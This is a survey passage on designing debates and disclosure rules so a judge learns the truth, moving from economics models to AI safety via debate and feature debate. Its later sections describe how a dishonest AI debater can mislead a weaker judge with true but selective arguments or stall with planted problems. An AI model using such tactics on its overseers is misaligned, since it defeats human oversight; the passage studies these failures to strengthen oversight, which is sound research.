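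The husband prefers something else, but if he keeps quiet, the claim succeeds and he gets 1, whereas a failed claim might leave him with nothing. Fan and Toni therefore give both debaters an *honesty reward* whenever a claim fails. For claims of this kind, the reward equals the debater's second-highest payoff, which is 1 for the husband. He then loses nothing by objecting, and truthful disclosure is a dominant strategy for both. With a reward of 0.5, he would stay silent, and the couple would wrongly conclude that fish and white wine suited them both best. With a reward above 2, he would invent an objection even to his favourite dinner.

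So the reward has to lie between the husband's second-highest and highest payoffs. These are private, so whoever sets the reward must already know something about the preferences the dialogue is supposed to reveal. The Vickrey auction, which inspired Fan and Toni, avoids this difficulty because the winner pays the highest losing bid, which somebody else made.

### Accepted but not true

Rahwan and Larson assume that the debaters know which arguments defeat which. The judge must know this too in order to compute an extension. In a real dispute, working out which arguments defeat which is often the hard part. Suppose the judge in the original bridge example does not understand that the certificate answers the complaint about the instrument. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts α1, α2, α4 and α5. Three of these are the developer's, so the developer no longer has any reason to hide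 the certificate, but the judge still wrongly dismisses the survey.

The debaters could argue about whether the certificate answers the complaint, and the judge could add those arguments to the graph. That helps if the new arguments are easier to assess than the old ones, but the judge must still decide which of them succeed. Structured argumentation makes part of that decision mechanical, because anyone can check whether a conclusion contradicts an assumption, but it does not settle whether to believe the rules that led to the conclusion. For example, a juror might reasonably reject the rule that a witness with poor eyesight is unreliable about everything.

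Even a judge who correctly identifies which arguments defeat which learns only which arguments survive the others. Pan and colleagues note that an argument in a debater's type need not be true, and that the debater need not even find it acceptable. The verifier checks whether a debater has some basis for making an argument, which is a much lower standard than truth. In Dung's example, the accusation of terrorism decides the debate because nobody answers it, and the judge would accept it even if it were false.

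When the rule is strategy-proof, the judge reaches the decision that the test would give if the judge could see every argument the debaters hold. That decision may still be wrong, and an extra argument can make an error more likely. Suppose that the ground is soft if the surveyor's instrument worked and firm if it did not, and that the certificate is correct with probability q. If the developer reveals the certificate, the judge accepts the survey and is right with probability q. If the developer hides it, the judge rejects the survey and is right with probability 1 − q. When q is below one half, the judge is therefore more likely to be right if the developer hides the certificate. A judge who knew q could give an unreliable certificate less weight, but Dung's graph cannot represent q, because each attack is either on the list or not.

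## Choosing a winner when debaters can show only part of their evidence

Debaters often leave out some of their arguments. Some arguments may hurt their own case, or the judge may not have time to hear everything. The judge then has to decide from a selection made by an interested party. But the judge can also learn from the selection, because a debater who shows a weak argument probably had nothing better.

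### What silence means

Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2 or 3, with equal odds. The seller knows the quality and can prove it, but cannot fake a proof. A judge estimates the quality, and the seller wants the estimate to be as high as possible. If sellers never showed their proof, the judge would estimate 2, the average. A seller with quality 3 would therefore prove it. The judge would then know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2 and lower the estimate for silence to 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 would prove it too. Only sellers with quality 1 would stay silent, and the judge would estimate 1 for them. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the judge learns the exact quality even though disclosure is voluntary.

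This works only if the judge is suspicious enough. A naive judge who estimates 2 whenever the seller is silent will overrate every product of quality 1. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a rival can also prove the quality but wants a low estimate, the seller will prove a 3 and the rival will prove a 1, so when both are silent the quality is 2, as the naive judge assumes. They also found settings in which a judge needs both competing speakers and sophisticated scepticism.

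Unravelling also requires the judge to know that the speaker has proof. Suppose there are twelve sellers, four each of quality 1, 2 and 3. Half of each group have proof, but the judge can't tell which half. The two sellers who can prove a 3 and the two who can prove a 2 do so. The other eight stay silent: all four of quality 1, two of quality 2 and two of quality 3. Their average quality is (4 + 4 + 6)/8 = 1.75. This is less than 2, so a seller who can prove a 2 still prefers to. But a seller who can prove a 1 now gains 0.75 by hiding it, and better sellers without proof lose as a result. If 90% of sellers had proof, the average quality of the silent sellers would be only 1.25.

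### The burden of proof

In Shin's (1994) *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator must decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. The arbitrator can check whatever the two parties submit, but not whether they have submitted everything, so the unravelling argument does not apply. As Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) summarise the model in *Debates and Decisions*, for each of several figures, each party may or may not learn whether the right amount is above or below it. In the equilibrium Shin found, each party reports only the information that favours it.

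The arbitrator then has to decide what to conclude when neither party presents evidence. In a simpler version, suppose the defendant owes either the full sum or nothing, with equal odds. If he owes it, the plaintiff can prove so with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, he can prove that with probability 0.5. Out of 100 cases, on average, neither party will have proof in 10 where he owes the money and 25 where he doesn't. The arbitrator should therefore put the chance that he owes it at 10/35, or about 29%, and reject the claim. The burden of proof falls on the plaintiff because she was more likely to have had proof. If the defendant's chance of having it rose to 0.9, the 25 cases would shrink to 5 and the probability that he owes the money would rise to two-thirds, so the burden would shift to him. Shin's model likewise gives the arbitrator a simple rule that depends on how well informed each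 party is likely to be.

### A judge with time for two arguments

These judges only react to what they hear, but a judge who announces a rule in advance can also influence what the debaters show, which is especially useful when time is short. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker has several equally reliable signals about whether something is good or bad, but can present only one. Under the best rule, the judge puts the signals in an arbitrary order and, if the speaker presents the third, for example, assumes that the first two were unfavourable.

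For example, suppose a speaker has two signals, each right 80% of the time, and can show the judge only one. If the speaker may choose either, a favourable signal raises the judge's belief from 50% to 73%. If the judge instead asks for the first signal whenever it is favourable, seeing it raises the belief to 80%. Seeing the second leaves the belief at 50%, because the two signals must then disagree. The order is arbitrary, but it lets the judge learn about both signals by seeing one.

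Glazer and Rubinstein studied the same problem with two debaters. A question has five aspects, each equally likely to favour either debater, independently of the others. The judge wants to side with whichever debater has at least three. Both debaters know all five aspects, and each can prove any aspect in its own favour. If one debater could show three, the judge would never make a mistake, so Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in the whole debate. They count the mistakes that the best rule of each kind makes over the 32 possible states:

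| Format | Mistakes out of 32 | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two aspects | 4 | 12.5% |
| Each shows one aspect, at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One shows an aspect, then the other replies with one | 3 | 9.4% |

With one speaker, a judge who accepts any two aspects makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which the speaker has exactly two. The best rule divides the aspects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires both arguments to come from the same group. Anyone with three aspects must have at least two in one group, so a speaker who deserves to win always does. The rule makes mistakes only in the four states where the speaker has exactly two aspects and both are in the same group.

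When both debaters speak at once, one optimal rule arranges the aspects in a circle, and debater 2 wins only by naming a neighbour of the aspect debater 1 names. In 22 states, the debater who should win is sure to win. In the other ten, each debater has to guess what the other will name and wins half the time, so the wrong debater wins in five states on average.

In the sequential format, debater 1 argues for one aspect and debater 2 must answer from a list that the judge has fixed in advance:

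| Debater 1's opening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning replies for debater 2 | 2 | 3 or 5 | 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 4 |

Debater 1's opening is safe only if debater 1 also holds every aspect that would answer it. Debater 1 therefore wins if it holds every aspect in at least one of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. It wrongly wins when it holds only 1 and 2 or only 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when it holds only 1, 3 and 5.

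No sequential rule makes fewer than three mistakes. Any rule gives debater 1 at most five winning sets like these, one for each opening. A winning set of one aspect causes at least five mistakes, and each set of two causes one. There are ten ways to hold exactly three aspects, and debater 1 should win in all of them, so each one that no winning set covers is another mistake. A set of three covers one of these ways and a set of two covers three. Five sets of three would therefore leave five uncovered. With one set of two, at least three are uncovered, which makes at least four mistakes in total. With two sets of two, at least one is uncovered, which makes at least three. Three or more sets of two cause at least three mistakes by themselves.

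### Why it matters what a reply answers

In the list above, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 answers the other. If they differed only in strength, one should beat the other whichever came first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model contains such a pair, even though all five aspects are equally informative and independent.

The reason is that the judge also learns from a reply what the debater could not say. Suppose debater 1 argues for aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with 3. Debater 2 would have won by replying with 2, so aspect 2 must favour debater 1. The judge now knows that 1 and 2 favour debater 1 and that 3 favours debater 2. Debater 1 needs only one of the remaining two aspects for a majority, so it has the majority with probability 3/4. If debater 2 had replied with 2, the judge could also have drawn an inference from the opening. Debater 1 starts with a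 safe aspect if it has one, so it can't hold both 3 and 4, or both 4 and 5. This leaves five possible states, and debater 1 has the majority in only one of them.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student can reply with evidence that it improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Some students may have chosen a nearby city because they thought neighbouring cities are alike, so another question used reports that seemed independent of each other, on which of two television channels was better on each weekday.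 To answer a report about Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's. Replying with Thursday's suggests that Wednesday's was unfavourable. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more experiments, but the answers suggest that preferring the closer reply need not be a fallacy.

Their best rule would be hard to use because it has no natural description. If the judge can refer to the five cities only as "Far East" or "not Far East", the best sequential rule makes seven mistakes. Under that rule, debater 2 must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another city outside the Far East. The one-speaker rule can be stated with the same two categories and makes four mistakes. The advantage of hearing both debaters therefore depends on having language precise enough to state the rule.

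The result also depends on what the debaters may say. Suppose debater 1 could claim, without proof, that three aspects favored him, and debater 2 won by proving one of those claims false. The judge would never be wrong, because debater 1 could list three true aspects if he had them and would otherwise have to include a false one. This debate needs only one proof, but Glazer and Rubinstein exclude it because they want to study how arguments answer one another. Their cap therefore limits the form of the debate as well as its length. In later work, they give an example in which the limit is on how much the judge can check. A judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses substantially contradict each other, but can investigate at most one of them.

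### When a judge can simply ask for the type

None of these rules requires debaters to reveal all their evidence. By the revelation principle, a designer could normally replace each rule with one under which debaters do reveal everything, but the principle can fail if the truth limits what people can say. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) characterises when it holds.

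Let M(θ) be the set of types that a debater of type θ can claim to be, including its own. The condition is that

if θ′ ∈ M(θ) and θ″ ∈ M(θ′), then θ″ ∈ M(θ).

In words, if Ann can pass for Beth, and Beth can pass for Carol, then Ann must be able to pass for Carol. Suppose that under some rule Beth gets the outcome she wants by claiming to be Carol. A truthful version of the rule must give Beth the same outcome when she says she is Beth. But then Ann can get it too, by claiming to be Beth. If Ann could already claim to be Carol, she could have had this outcome under the old rule and didn't want it, so nothing has changed. If she couldn't, the outcome is newly available to her under the truthful rule, and she may take it.

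The condition holds if a debater can show any subset of its arguments. To pass for another type, a debater must then show that type's whole set, and a subset of a subset is a subset of the original. So the condition holds for Rahwan and Larson's debaters, who can hide arguments but can't invent them.

The condition can fail when there is a cap on how much evidence debaters can show. Suppose there are two documents, a and b, and the judge has time to look at only one. Debaters say which documents they have and show one as support, and those who claim both must show a. A debater with only a can claim to have both, and a debater with both can claim to have only b by showing b. But a debater with only a can't claim to have only b, having no b to show, so the condition fails.

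A judge who wants to reward exactly the debaters who have b can do so by rewarding anyone who claims to have only b. Debaters who have both a and b will then understate their evidence. No truthful rule can achieve the same result under the same reporting requirements, because debaters who claim both are asked to show a, so those who have only a could make the same claim and get the reward. The judge could fix this by asking debaters who claim both to show b instead. A judge who wanted to reward holders of a would still need to see a, so the document to ask for depends on the decision.

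In *Implementation with Partial Verification* (2001), Singh and Wittman describe Green and Laffont's condition as necessary and sufficient but suggest that it may be too restrictive. They also consider rules that work without truthful reports. Heckett and Conitzer note that the best rule is generally easy to compute when the revelation principle holds but tends to be hard to compute when it fails.

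### Counting what a debater could have shown

Even when a judge limits how much evidence debaters can show, the judge can gauge how much they have by making suitable evidence harder to find. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician asks two economists for four historical precedents each. The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name is irrelevant to minimum wages, but the economist with 32 precedents is more likely to find such countries than the one with 8.

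Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a rule that works even if neither economist knows which precedents the other has. The politician gives every possible set of four precedents a random rank, separately for each economist, and publishes the list. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist should submit their highest-ranked set whatever the other does, so neither needs beliefs about the other's type.

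Let C_w be the options available to the side that deserves to win and C_l those available to the side that deserves to lose. The highest-ranked option on the table is equally likely to be any of them, so on average the wrong side wins with probability

|C_l| / (|C_w| + |C_l|).

Some list must do at least as well as the average. If the numbers of options vary across states of the world, the bound is the average of this fraction over the states.

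The economists have 35,960 and 70 sets of four, so the error is at most 70/36,030, or about 0.19%. The same formula shows how much the politician gains by asking for more precedents:

| Precedents each must cite | Options with 32 precedents | Options with 8 precedents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |
| 5 | 201,376 | 56 | 0.03% |

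At nine precedents, the weaker economist could not comply, and the politician would need no ranking at all.

For some games with private information, no rule can do much better than this. Suppose there are m possible actions, the deserving side has all of them, and its opponent has a random n of them. Heckett and Conitzer prove that every rule then has an error of at least n/(2m). The three-move version of rock-paper-scissors, with its minimum error of 1/6, is the case where m = 3 and n = 1. Random ranking has an average error of n/(m + n) in these games, which is less than twice the minimum.

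### If the debaters know each other's options

The politician can use a much more accurate rule when each economist knows exactly which precedents the other can cite. The politician again considers every set of four precedents for each economist, 129,369,900 sets in all, and highlights each one with probability 0.0045. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. For every pair of highlighted sets, one from each economist, the politician tosses a coin before the debate to decide which would win and publishes the result. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, a coin toss decides the debate.

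The better-supported economist will have about 162 highlighted sets. The other will have 0.3 on average, and none at all in 73% of debates. If the weaker economist has exactly one, each of the 162 has an even chance of beating it, so almost certainly at least one does. More generally, if the weaker economist has Y highlighted sets, any one of the stronger economist's sets beats them all with probability 2^(−Y). If the stronger economist has X of them, the probability that none does is

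(1 − 2^(−Y))^X.

Even with X = 162 and Y = 5, this is only 0.6%, and the weaker economist has five highlighted sets in fewer than 2 debates in 100,000. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician's average error is at most 0.0035%, more than fifty times smaller than the bound from ranking. Their proof uses cautious estimates, and averaging the formula directly over the likely values of X and Y gives about 0.00002%.

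The stronger economist has to know which highlighted sets the other holds in order to pick one that beats them. Without that knowledge, a highlighted set would have no better than an even chance of beating another.

Heckett and Conitzer also prove a general result about r, the ratio of the deserving side's options to its opponent's, which is about 514 for the economists. If the debaters know each other's options, the smallest achievable error falls faster than 1/r, 1/r² or any other inverse power of r as r becomes very large. The result is less impressive at ordinary ratios. The simple formula they use to prove it gives a bound of about 3.8% for the economists. The figure of 0.0035% comes from a longer formula with settings chosen for this case.

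To make these rules practical, the politician could publish a short formula that scrambles each set into a number, rather than the full table of verdicts, which has about 65 million rows and as many columns. A computer could check an economist's 35,960 sets in seconds. However, the proofs assume truly random choices, and Heckett and Conitzer leave open the question of when debaters will respond well to a rule in compressed form.

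### Why perfect rules are hard to find

A random rule may be very good, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that finding out whether a perfect rule exists, one that never picks the wrong side, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Checking a rule is easy because, once it is fixed, the debaters face zero-sum games whose values a computer can work out in a reasonable time. To show that finding a perfect rule is hard, Heckett and Conitzer turn satisfiability, a famous hard problem, into a debate. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x is true or y is true", holds.

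The debate has one state of the world for each variable and one for each clause. In the state for y, debater 1 deserves to win and can say "y is true" or "y is false". Debater 2 can point to y in any clause. In the state for the clause "x is true or y is true", debater 2 deserves to win and can point to x or to y as the variable that makes the clause true. Debater 1 can say "x is false" or "y is false". The debaters speak at the same time, so under a perfect rule the deserving debater must have a move that beats every move its opponent could make.

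Suppose debater 2's winning move for this clause is to point to y. The rule must then let that move beat "y is false". But debater 2 can make the same move in the state for y, where debater 1 needs a winning move. That move can't be "y is false", so it must be "y is true". Debater 1's winning moves therefore give every variable a value, and debater 2's winning moves pick a variable in each clause whose value makes the clause true. A perfect rule exists exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a fast way of finding perfect rules would also solve satisfiability quickly.

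The result holds whether or not the debaters know each other's options, because in the hard cases that Heckett and Conitzer construct, each debater's own options reveal the state, so neither debater knows anything the other doesn't. The result is also compatible with the tiny errors in the economists' debate, because it concerns the worst cases, where the two sides may have similar numbers of options, and requires the error to be exactly zero.

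If no perfect rule exists, the best one may leave some verdicts to chance. Heckett and Conitzer show this by adding a fourth move to their version of rock-paper-scissors. In 90% of debates, the deserving side still has one move, which beats its opponent's only move. In 6%, it has the three usual moves and its opponent has all four. In the remaining 4%, it has only the fourth move and its opponent has the usual three. A rule that tosses a coin whenever someone plays the fourth move against one of the usual three has an error of 5%. Any rule that names a definite winner for every pair of moves has an error of at least 5.6%.

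### Keeping to the rule

All these results about announced rules assume that the judge will follow the rule after hearing the debate, and that the debaters expect this. The judge might be tempted to break the rule even if it was the best one to announce, because the arguments could show that following it would mean choosing the wrong side.

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein examine whether this temptation arises under their best sequential rule. They treat the judge as a third player who hears both arguments and then decides freely, and they find that the rule is still an equilibrium. For instance, after a reply of 3 to aspect 1, debater 1 probably has the majority. The rule already declares debater 1 the winner, so the judge has no reason to depart from it.

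But the same game has other equilibria. In one they find particularly natural, debater 1 argues for the first aspect that favours it, and debater 2 replies with the next one that favours debater 2. The judge assumes that each has skipped only aspects that favour the other, counts the aspects known to favour each side, and gives ties to debater 1. The judge then decides wrongly in seven of the 32 possible states instead of three. For example, if only 1 and 2 favour debater 1, debater 2 answers 1 with 3. The judge correctly infers that 2 also favours debater 1, but then wrongly finds for debater 1 by two aspects to one, because nobody has mentioned 4 or 5. A judge who can commit to a rule can choose the better equilibrium, but otherwise either may result.

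The economists' ranking has a similar weakness. If both economists expect the politician to follow it, the higher-ranked set is more likely to come from the one with more precedents, so the politician has good reason to follow it. But if they suspect that the politician will choose whichever four cases sound more striking, each will submit their four most striking cases, and the politician will learn very little from the ranks about which economist had more precedents.

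## AI debate when both debaters know the facts

In Glazer and Rubinstein's debates about five aspects, both debaters know everything and only the judge is in the dark. Research on AI debate began with the same arrangement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem in training AI systems. Developers often have people rate a system's answers, but this fails if a question is so hard that people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They proposed having a second system look for the flaws:

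1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, with each system maximising its own probability of winning.

For example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which is warmer. The first points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the line of argument on which the debaters still disagree. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards a system can answer questions without debating.

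The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say its truth in any particular setting is an empirical question, so the proposal assumes it. They hope that, if the claim is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium. They prove that optimal debaters with unlimited computing power can settle much harder questions than the judge could check alone, but the judge in that proof is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem. A human judge may start with a false belief, and the honest debater's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

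### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image and took turns revealing its nonzero pixels to a judge, four or six in all. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from that many randomly chosen pixels. One program had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, but neither could fake a pixel. The judge was right this often:

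| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results in the last column are usually the ones quoted, but they aren't directly comparable with the random-pixel results. Once the liar has committed to a digit, the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, although the honest program gets credit for an image only if it can beat all nine possible lies. In the middle column, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as with random pixels, and debate adds 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

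The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. The experiment therefore approximates best play against a fixed judge, but does not show whether training would produce such play. The debaters' only advantage was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues chose this as a substitute for debaters that reason better than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a warning by Kenton and colleagues about later experiments of this kind. They argued that tests should not rely on an information gap alone, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge.

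### The debate as a formal game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the proposal into a formal game:

1. Chance draws a world w from a distribution π and shows it to both debaters, along with a question.
2. The debaters choose answers a_1 and a_2 at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
4. The judge runs one experiment, which reveals something about w.
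5. The debaters receive utilities u_1 and u_2 = −u_1, which depend on the transcript and the result of the experiment.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher utility becomes the outcome, and a tie is broken at random. The distance between this answer and the truth is the *debate error*.

Both debaters see w and the judge does not, so this is a common knowledge debate in Heckett and Conitzer's terms. Once both debaters have answered, each knows everything the other knows, so backward induction gives the value of the argument stage for every pair of answers. The debaters can therefore choose their answers knowing the value of each pair.

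Kovařík and Carey suggest an extension in which the debaters again have private types. Debater 1 sees only an observation I_1(w), and debater 2 sees only I_2(w). In a debate about where a user should eat, one system might have read the user's old reviews and the other the restaurants' menus. Each debater's observation is its type, and π provides the common prior. Each debater must now allow for rebuttals it can't foresee, as Ann did, and backward induction no longer works position by position. Their results all concern debaters who see everything.

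A debate is *truth-promoting* if, in every world that could occur, every outcome that can arise in a Nash equilibrium is correct. It is *ε-truth-promoting* if every such outcome is within ε of the truth. This is a demanding standard, since a debate fails it if even one equilibrium is bad. A weaker version requires only that the average error over all worlds be at most ε.

### Debating one feature at a time

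Kovařík and Carey study a simple version called *feature debate* to get definite results. The world is a list of features, w_1, w_2 and so on, each between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image. The question is about the value of some function f(w), which is also between 0 and 1. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The model excludes lies about features because the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check that feature and penalise the liar.

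The judge starts with the distribution π, updates it on the revealed features and ends with an expected value for f, written f̂. Debater 1's utility is

u_1 = |f̂ − a_2| − |f̂ − a_1|.

Each debater's payoff is its opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus its own distance from it. If debater 1 answers 0.7, debater 2 answers 0.3 and the judge's final belief is 0.6, debater 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

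The debater with the higher answer tries to push f̂ up, and the other tries to push it down. Suppose both argue as well as possible. Let L be the judge's final belief if the debater pushing down speaks second, and H the final belief if the debater pushing up does. The second speaker can respond to everything the first has said, so L is never above H. Kovařík and Carey prove that if a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval from L to H.

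Debater 1's expected utility is the distance from a_2 to this interval minus the distance from a_1 to it. (The paper's proof gives half this amount, which doesn't affect the result.) So each debater does best to answer inside the interval, whatever its opponent answers. Neither debater's expected utility depends on where the truth lies within the interval, or on whether it lies there at all.

If f depends on at most N features, either debater alone can reveal all of them and so bring the judge to f(w). L and H therefore both equal f(w), and the only optimal answer is the true one.

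### True arguments for a wrong answer

With too few rounds, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose f is 1 if three particular bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's initial belief that f is 1 is 1/8. In fact all three bits are 1, and each debater may reveal one feature. The debater pushing up reveals one of the bits, which raises the judge's belief to 1/4. The debater pushing down reveals an irrelevant feature, which leaves it there. The order makes no difference, so L and H are both 1/4, and both debaters answer 1/4 although the truth is 1.

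A debater who told the truth against an opponent who answered 1/4 would get |1/4 − 1/4| − |1/4 − 1| = −3/4. If both told the truth, either could gain by switching to 1/4. With two arguments each, both would answer 1/2. They would reach the truth only with three, because one side needs three arguments to prove its case and the other only has to avoid helping. Neither debater has said anything false about a bit, so the central claim about refuting lies gives no protection, and the judge sees no disagreement that would signal a problem.

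The XOR question, whether the number of 1s is odd, is harder still. If the bits are fair, the judge stays at 1/2 while even one bit is hidden, so both debaters answer 1/2 unless one of them has time to reveal every bit. That answer is off by 1/2 in every world, whereas in the three-bit AND debate the judge gets the right answer in the seven worlds that contain a 0, because the debater pushing the judge's estimate down reveals a 0.

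XOR can also make a judge swing between confident opinions. Suppose there are ten bits, each with only a 1% chance of being 1, and all ten happen to be 1. The number of 1s is even, so the true XOR is 0. The judge initially gives "odd" a 9% probability. This rises to 92% after the debaters reveal one bit, falls to 7% after two, and rises to 93% after three, because each time the judge is fairly sure that no more 1s are coming. Irving and colleagues had already warned that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge near the end, and suggested asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

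Speaking last is a great advantage in such a debate. If both answers lie between L and H, the last speaker gets |a_1 − a_2|, which can be as large as H − L. In the ten-bit example with one argument each, L is 0.09 and H is 0.92. The truth can't be close to both ends of a wide interval, so optimal play can produce an error of at least half its width. Developers can therefore check for large errors without knowing the right answer, by reversing the speaking order and measuring how much the utilities change. But a small change doesn't rule out large errors. The order makes no difference in the AND debate or the XOR debate with fair bits, and the answers there are wrong by 3/4 and 1/2 respectively.

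A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey modify a question by adding an unlikely problem that would make the answer 0, along with an equally unlikely fix that cancels it. At first the problem has no effect on the judge's belief, because it is so unlikely. But if the problem and the fix are both present in the actual world, the dishonest debater can reveal the problem. The judge's belief then drops to 0, and the honest debater must use an argument to reveal the fix. If the honest debater needs three features to prove its case and each side has five arguments, three such problems leave it with only two arguments for the three features. Some problems might take several arguments to fix, so the dishonest debater could stall with even fewer arguments of its own.

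These failures depend heavily on the rule that a debater may speak about only one feature at a time. The three-bit AND debate would be easy if a debater could claim that all three bits were 1 and the opponent had to disprove it, as in the format that Glazer and Rubinstein excluded. For XOR with 1,024 bits, a debater could state whether each half contains an odd number of 1s. The opponent would choose the half it disputed, and ten steps would narrow the dispute to a single bit.

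Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims like these, which commit a debater to a position, may be critical to the success of debate. Irving and colleagues built a game around them in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. One player might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The other must then explain the green some other way, perhaps as grass, and defend that explanation when questioned about the surrounding area. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, but they had played it only informally. Li and colleagues are warier of claims that depend on every piece of evidence, as AND and XOR do, and under their rules a debater who relies on such a claim loses.

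### Evidence that adds up

Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence for or against an answer. Kovařík and Carey model this with features that are independent given the answer. If a piece of evidence has strength 1 when it doubles the odds of the answer it favours, strength 2 when it quadruples them, and so on, the judge can add up the strengths on each side.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The evidence for "yes" has strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the evidence for "no" has strengths 2 and 1. Each debater shows its strongest evidence first, and a debater who runs out shows something irrelevant. After one argument each, "yes" is ahead by 1, so the judge gives it odds of two to one, or 67%. The probability rises to 80% after two arguments each and 94% after four, which is what all the evidence supports. Each debater's best arguments are the same whatever the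 order, so L equals H and each number of rounds has a single optimal answer.

That answer may still favor the wrong side if the debate is short. Suppose "yes" has one piece of evidence of strength 3 and "no" has six of strength 1. After one argument each, the judge puts "yes" at 80%, although the full evidence would put it at 11%. Measured in strength, the error is the difference between the two sides' unshown evidence. If the judge knows how many pieces exist and that debaters show their strongest first, the last argument on each side sets an upper limit on how much that side's hidden evidence could add.

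A short debate can also come close to the truth if most features have little effect on the answer. Kovařík and Carey consider questions in which the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. Their proof implies an error of at most 0.11 after 15 rounds and 0.006 after 55, even though the world has infinitely many features. This result doesn't cover the AND question, because its third bit alone can change the answer from 0 to 1.

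### If the judge ignores selection

The judge in feature debate treats each revealed feature as if it had been picked at random, even though a debater chose it to influence the answer. This assumption causes the failure in the three-bit AND debate. The debater who wants a lower answer would have revealed a 0 if there had been one, so if it makes an irrelevant argument instead, all three bits must be 1. A judge who reasons this way can answer 0 if anyone reveals a 0 and 1 otherwise. Truthful answers are then optimal in all eight worlds, even though each debater makes only one argument.

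The inference from silence is safe only if the judge knows what the debater could see. If the debater pushing down had seen only the first two bits and stayed silent, the judge would still put the third at 1/2, unless the other debater revealed it. The judge can't draw such a simple inference when the answer is the XOR of many bits, because a bit doesn't favour either side until the others are known. If one debater can reveal every relevant feature, it makes no difference whether the judge is naive, because the judge ends up seeing all of them.

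Human judges probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which some receivers did not fully account for senders' selection of the evidence. Selection, rather than concealment, was often the main source of distortion.

A naive judge can still decide well if both sides select the evidence they present. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and mistakes the litigants' evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence. Similarly, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* finds that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication.

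How well debate works when both debaters know the facts depends on how the rules limit each side. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example, shown here with 100 studies on each side. One study in five estimates a policy's effect at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the average is 5. One side wants a high estimate, the other wants a low one, and the judge averages whatever they publish. If each side publishes 20 studies, the judge sees 20 nines and 20 fours and estimates 6.5. If every study instead has its own slot, which stays empty when the owner withholds the study, the judge sees 20 nines and 80 fours and estimates 5.

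Cao and Sun prove that equal exposure of this second kind leads to the right answer in large samples if both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. The result also holds if each side sees only its own studies, as long as those studies are enough to learn the true effect. Feature debate gives both sides the same number of arguments, which is closer to the first kind of equal exposure. A side with a few striking pieces of evidence therefore has too much influence until it runs out of them.

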